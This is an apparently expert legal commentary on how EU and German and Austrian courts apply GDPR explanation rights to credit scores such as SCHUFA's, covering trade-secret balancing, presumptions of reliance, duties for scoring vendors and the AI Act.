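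Richard de la Tour thought that the GDPR called for a balance between access and trade secrets. He considered the argument for ignoring trade secrets altogether, which relied on a recital of the 2016 directive that protects them. It says that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data. But recital 63 of the GDPR says that access should not harm trade secrets, and that this should not lead to a refusal of all information. Pikamäe had read recital 63 as guaranteeing a minimum of information in every case. In his view, an agency could keep its algorithm secret but could not use that as a reason to refuse to give any information.

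The Court agreed that the interests must be balanced and assigned that task to the competent data protection authority or court. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to that authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court adapted this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment under which a national court may inspect personal data before deciding whether to disclose all or part of them to the opposing party.

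In the example, the authority could inspect the full table and confirm that the applicant's score was 52.5. It might then allow the agency to keep the table secret but order it to tell her the four values she received. The judgment leaves some practical points unclear. The company must submit material if it considers the information protected, so on a literal reading it would have to do so whenever it withholds something on that ground, even if nobody has complained. The Court set no deadline and did not say who should start the procedure.

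Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts, because people have no right to the algorithm. This reasoning is convincing for source code and complicated formulas, but less so for weights and thresholds, which a layperson can understand and an agency may still want to hide.

### Why Austria's exclusion fails

The Vienna court's final question concerned section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act. As a rule, this provision denies access that would endanger a trade secret, regardless of how important the information is to the person or how little the company would lose by disclosing it. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict access to protect the rights of others, but only where this is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The Court held that section 4(6) is incompatible with Article 15(1)(h) because, as it had reasoned in SCHUFA, a member state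 may not fix in advance the result of balancing competing rights and interests.

The words "as a rule" in section 4(6) allow exceptions but still make refusal the starting point, and the Court did not discuss whether exceptions could save the provision. According to datenschutz-notizen, section 4(6) remains on the statute book, but Austrian authorities and courts may no longer apply it. The data protection authority has informed the industry association for financial service providers of this in a circular.

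### The objections from both sides

The Vienna court raised the main objection to showing secrets only to an authority or a court. If CK never sees the details, she can't check whether they are accurate, and she may be unable to contest the decision effectively. The best reply is that someone independent can check them for her, whereas previously the company alone decided what to reveal. The authority or court can also order disclosure if she needs the information to defend her rights. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* takes this view and calls the procedure a first step, but notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weighting.

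This reply works only if the authority can find the errors. The Vienna court needed an expert just to work out what to ask for, and an official who knows nothing of CK's life may not notice that an entry about her is wrong. Letting her lawyer see the material under a duty of confidentiality would help. The trade secrets directive has a model for this. When a court restricts access to documents, at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers must still be able to see them. But that rule was written for lawsuits over misused trade secrets. The Vienna court had asked what minimum rights CK should have if only the authority saw the secret, and the Court of Justice did not list any.

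Companies, by contrast, worry that their secrets will leak. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, even after they leave office, and the authorities could already demand any information they needed for their work. The greater risk is that an authority or court weighs the interests and decides in favour of disclosure. A company can reduce that risk by explaining its decisions well from the start, because a person who understands the result has less need to see the secret information.

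Good explanations can leak information too. Each letter in the example reveals a few thresholds and point differences, and a competitor who collected enough letters could reconstruct most of the table. The agency could make this harder by stating only which changes would have led to acceptance, without giving the scores. Reconstructing a larger model would also take far more letters.

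## How national courts have applied the rulings and what vendors must change

A bank that turns down a loan application often gives no reasons. The applicant can ask the credit agency whether and when it sent the bank a score, but she can't see how the bank used it. After the SCHUFA judgment, her right to an explanation depended on that use, because a score counts as a decision only if the bank drew strongly on it. The Court of Justice had not said who must prove this, and German courts disagreed with each other about it.

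### Bayreuth and Munich

*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, a judgment of the Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth) of 29 April 2025, concerns a woman who applied to a series of banks for consumer loans of 2,500 or 3,000 euros and was refused every time. She told the court that she felt like an outcast. The judges went through SCHUFA's list of transmitted scores with her, and for each entry she had to state that the recipient had turned her down. They believed her on 19 enquiries.

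The court then presumed that the banks had relied on the scores. It reasoned that companies pay SCHUFA for them and that in mass lending it would be highly unusual for someone to re-examine a refusal after a bad report. For larger loans, it accepted that a score might be one criterion among several. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption, but it offered no evidence of how its customers decide. It pointed instead to a contract clause that forbids them to process the score further by automated means, but the clause did not rebut the presumption.

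The court ordered SCHUFA to state, for each score, what the result would have been without each entry. Removing entries one at a time can hide their combined effect. If a person has three recent loan enquiries and any two are enough to lower her score, removing one changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group such entries and give the score without the whole group. It also awarded the woman 3,000 euros in damages.

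The appeal court in Munich was much stricter. In a notice of 14 July 2025, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025), it said it intended to dismiss the appeal of a man who wanted SCHUFA to stop scoring him by purely automated means. He had not named a single contract that had failed because of a score, and the court said he would have had to prove that the score guided every credit decision about him.

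The Munich judges doubted that this is common. German lending law requires banks to consider income, assets and security as well. SCHUFA reports past payment defaults along with the score, and a bank might refuse a loan because of the defaults alone. A mail-order shop that receives a bad report will usually just ask for payment in advance, which in the court's view only denies the customer a privilege.

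The contrast comes partly from what the two claimants wanted. The man in the Munich case sought a general ban, and the Bayreuth court also rejected the woman's requests for one. The courts' real disagreement was about what a judge may infer about a lender. Without having heard evidence from a bank, the Munich court inferred from banks' legal duties that they look beyond the score, while the Bayreuth court, also without such evidence, inferred from the economics of small loans that they don't.

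Munich was closer to the general trend. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused most German civil courts of "business as usual". She argued that they had found new arguments for keeping their old case law and were failing in their duty to make EU law effective. Her title, roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness", plays on the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make EU rights practically impossible to enforce. Three weeks later, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, relied on the principle of effectiveness.

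### The four judgments of 21 October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against SCHUFA together, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the reasons are almost word for word the same, though the letters, scores and banks differ.

The lead case began with a letter that SCHUFA sent to a man on 4 October 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter's table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or the length of his credit history. The letter also gave a base score of 20.22 percent. In SCHUFA's replies to a single bank, the estimated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. The letter did not explain this more than tenfold difference.

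The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed one man's claim for an explanation of his SCHUFA score. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weight of the criteria that influenced the score most and to explain how meaningful the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed in this case and three others and won all four appeals, so the Dresden court must hear the cases again.

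SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. The Federal Court of Justice held that calculating a score is a decision, but that it affects a person significantly only if a company relies heavily on it. The Dresden court must now examine this for each score. The claimants must also reword their requests, because the Federal Court of Justice found "most strongly" and "meaningfulness" too vague for an order. Paragraph 37a, the new German scoring rule, also refers to the criteria that weighed most, so people who copy its wording into a claim may have the same problem.

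The court held that consumers still bear the burden of proof, but they only have to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision close in time. Courts must then presume that the decision was largely due to the score, unless the agency casts doubt on this. The court reasoned that the right would otherwise have no practical effect, because none of the three parties has all the information. It expressly rejected the stricter standards of the appeal courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. It also dismissed the argument that banks must by law assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not establish how much weight they give the score in practice.

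Munich's other argument may still work as a way to rebut the presumption. If a bank's file shows that the bank refuses everyone with an unpaid court-confirmed debt, the score made no difference. But the agency would need the bank's help to prove this, and a bank has little reason to share its files for someone else's lawsuit.

Where the presumption holds, SCHUFA has to explain much more than it did in 2023. According to Pfitzer, it must say which criteria it used to rate each type of data and how it weighted the types against each other. It must also address obvious inconsistencies, such as widely differing scores. It can't refuse merely by claiming that this would reveal a trade secret, because a court or authority has to weigh the interests. But the GDPR does not entitle people to learn how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

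The duty may not cover the base score at all. SCHUFA says it calculates this figure only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to companies. If the Dresden court confirms this, no company can have relied on the base score, and the man in the lead case has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how SCHUFA arrived at 20.22 percent. This is logical but awkward for consumers, because the base score was the number they saw first when they asked about themselves.

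### Explanation only after harm

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares the presumption to lightning and thunder. If a refusal soon follows a score, courts assume that the score caused it. Hubrig welcomes this as an end to the bank and SCHUFA blaming each other. She slightly overstates the effect when she says that the burden of proof is reversed, since the agency only has to cast doubt on the presumption, not prove the opposite.

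Her main criticism is that people get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In her view, a right meant to give people control over their data then only helps them limit the damage. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year would indeed benefit most from an explanation now, while they can still correct a mistake.

The Federal Court of Justice could have read the right more broadly, because Article 15(1)(h) requires information "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers. But a right that applied to every score would have made the "draws strongly" test pointless for explanations. The German legislature has since eased the problem with Paragraph 37a, which took effect two days after Hubrig published her comment. As worded, its duty to explain a score on request does not depend on a refusal. People in other member states still have only the GDPR.

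### Austria, and the end of OQ's case

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, also requires an actual decision. In the case it decided on 11 June 2026, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the agency for information. The data protection authority found that the agency had failed to explain its scoring, and the Federal Administrative Court agreed. It found that the company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice after a negative report, and considered that possibility sufficient.

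The agency objected to being held responsible for having "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof quashed the ruling because the lower court had not established whether the company had decided anything about this man. It did not decide whether a shop's insistence on advance payment significantly affects a customer. Its judgment contains no presumption like the German one. However, it faulted the lower court for missing findings rather than the man for missing proof, so complaints in Austria may be easier to bring than they appear.

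OQ, the woman whose complaint led to the SCHUFA judgment, won her case before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden in late 2025. The court held that SCHUFA's information was insufficient and that the data protection commissioner of Hesse must act against the company. The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland gives the file number as 6 K 788/20.WI, the same number under which the court referred questions in her case to the Court of Justice in 2021.

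SCHUFA had given OQ a standard list of the data types it uses and referred her to explanations on its website, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In June 2020, the commissioner accepted this response, along with the argument that disclosing the weights would make SCHUFA lose a competitive advantage. The court required an individual account of how SCHUFA had used her data, but let the commissioner choose how to enforce this. The judgment obliged the commissioner to make SCHUFA improve its answer, but seven years after her complaint, OQ had not yet received the improved answer.

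### SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score

By then SCHUFA was already replacing the scoring system in dispute. Blasek counts the Court of Justice's case law and the draft of Paragraph 37a among the reasons for the company's transparency initiative. According to taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026), the new score of March 2026 adds up points for twelve criteria and should completely replace the old scores by the end of 2028.

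A sum of points is much easier to explain than the old percentages. A person who can see how many points she received for each criterion, and how many were possible, can check the total. She also knows how SCHUFA rated her data and how much each item counted, which is most of what the Federal Court of Justice asks for.

Even with the new score available, a bank may still receive an old score until the end of 2028, or a score from another SCHUFA model, such as the one for mortgages. A customer could therefore study the twelve criteria behind her new score and never learn about the score the bank used. Hubrig calls the criteria only supposedly transparent. The consumer federation vzbv points out that the score is still statistical profiling, even with the points published. vzbv has made some progress on its demand for a legal presumption, now that the Federal Court of Justice has made reliance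 easier to prove.

### Questions for vendors of other scores

Many companies sell assessments of people that have nothing to do with loans, such as software that ranks job applicants, screens tenants or flags suspected fraud. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these products. Its SCHUFA judgment concerned a credit agency's score, so applying it to other vendors means extending it by analogy. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, the think tank cep expects the judgment's reasoning to carry over to other forms of profiling, and possibly to recommendations that AI prepares for human decision-makers.

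The analogy is strongest for a vendor that, like SCHUFA, collects its own data, decides how to score people and sells the results to many customers. It is weaker for a vendor that only runs software on an employer's data, following the employer's instructions. The employer is then normally the controller and must provide the explanation itself. It probably can't explain a model that somebody else built, so its contract should require the vendor to supply an explanation for each result.

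Any vendor first has to find out how customers use its output, and asking whether a human makes the final decision is not enough. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants for a job and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. She may often depart from the ranking among those 20, so she can truthfully say that she makes the final decision. But nobody reads the other 380 applications, so the ranking alone determined their outcome. The vendor would learn more by asking how far down the list the recruiter reads, whether the software hides any applicants, and how often a low-ranked applicant gets an interview.

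OLG München suggested that SCHUFA could have its customers promise in their contracts to consider factors besides a bad score. The Bayreuth judgment and the Federal Court of Justice's reasoning on banking law suggest that such a promise carries little weight without evidence that customers keep it. A vendor that wants to rebut a presumption of reliance will need customers to record their reasons and disclose them in a dispute. If the records show that customers almost always follow the score, the vendor should treat the score as a decision.

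It is uncertain whether courts would extend the German presumption to hiring. When 400 people apply for one job, 399 will be rejected whatever their scores, so a rejection soon after a score proves much less than it does with a small loan. But the court eased the burden of proof because borrowers know little about the bank's process, and rejected applicants know just as little about the employer's. A court might require one more fact, such as that the employer used the ranking to choose whom to interview.

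If the output is a decision, the vendor needs one of the exceptions to the prohibition. LG Bayreuth rejected the contract exception because SCHUFA had no contract with the woman. A vendor could reply that the GDPR refers to a contract with "a" controller, which might include the employer or landlord, but would still have to show that an automated decision is necessary. Consent is no easier to rely on here than in lending. Vendors can use Paragraph 37a only in Germany, and only if they meet its conditions. It doesn't cover fraud prevention, so fraud vendors aren't bound by its bans on certain data but also can't use it as an exception.

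The vendor must offer a real human review. SCHUFA already let people dispute and correct individual entries, but LG Bayreuth distinguished this from the right to human intervention in the scoring itself, which SCHUFA's procedure did not provide. The reviewer must be able to see the data, hear the person's objection and change or withdraw the result, not just confirm that the software ran correctly. If she changes or withdraws the result, the vendor must tell the customer.

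Vendors need records to do all this. The German claimants are still disputing scores from 2022 and 2023 in late 2026, so a vendor that updates its model every month should keep the model version and inputs behind each result for as long as people can reasonably dispute it, although the GDPR does not let it keep personal data indefinitely.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws add duties, mainly for companies that use scores. One is the 2023 consumer credit directive, which covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. It is the source of German borrowers' right to an explanation and a human review when a credit check involves automated processing. The directive calls this "human intervention" and also lets borrowers state their views. Member states had to apply their own versions from 20 November 2026.

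The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act does not list tenant screening separately, but a tenant score that is really a credit score would fall under the credit category. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. It is debatable whether a simple table of points counts as an AI system.

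Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask the company that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will be most useful to people whose lender or employer weighed a score together with other evidence, because the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover those decisions.

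The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment. This amendment is separate from the one on the GDPR. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so rejected applicants probably can't rely on it before then either.
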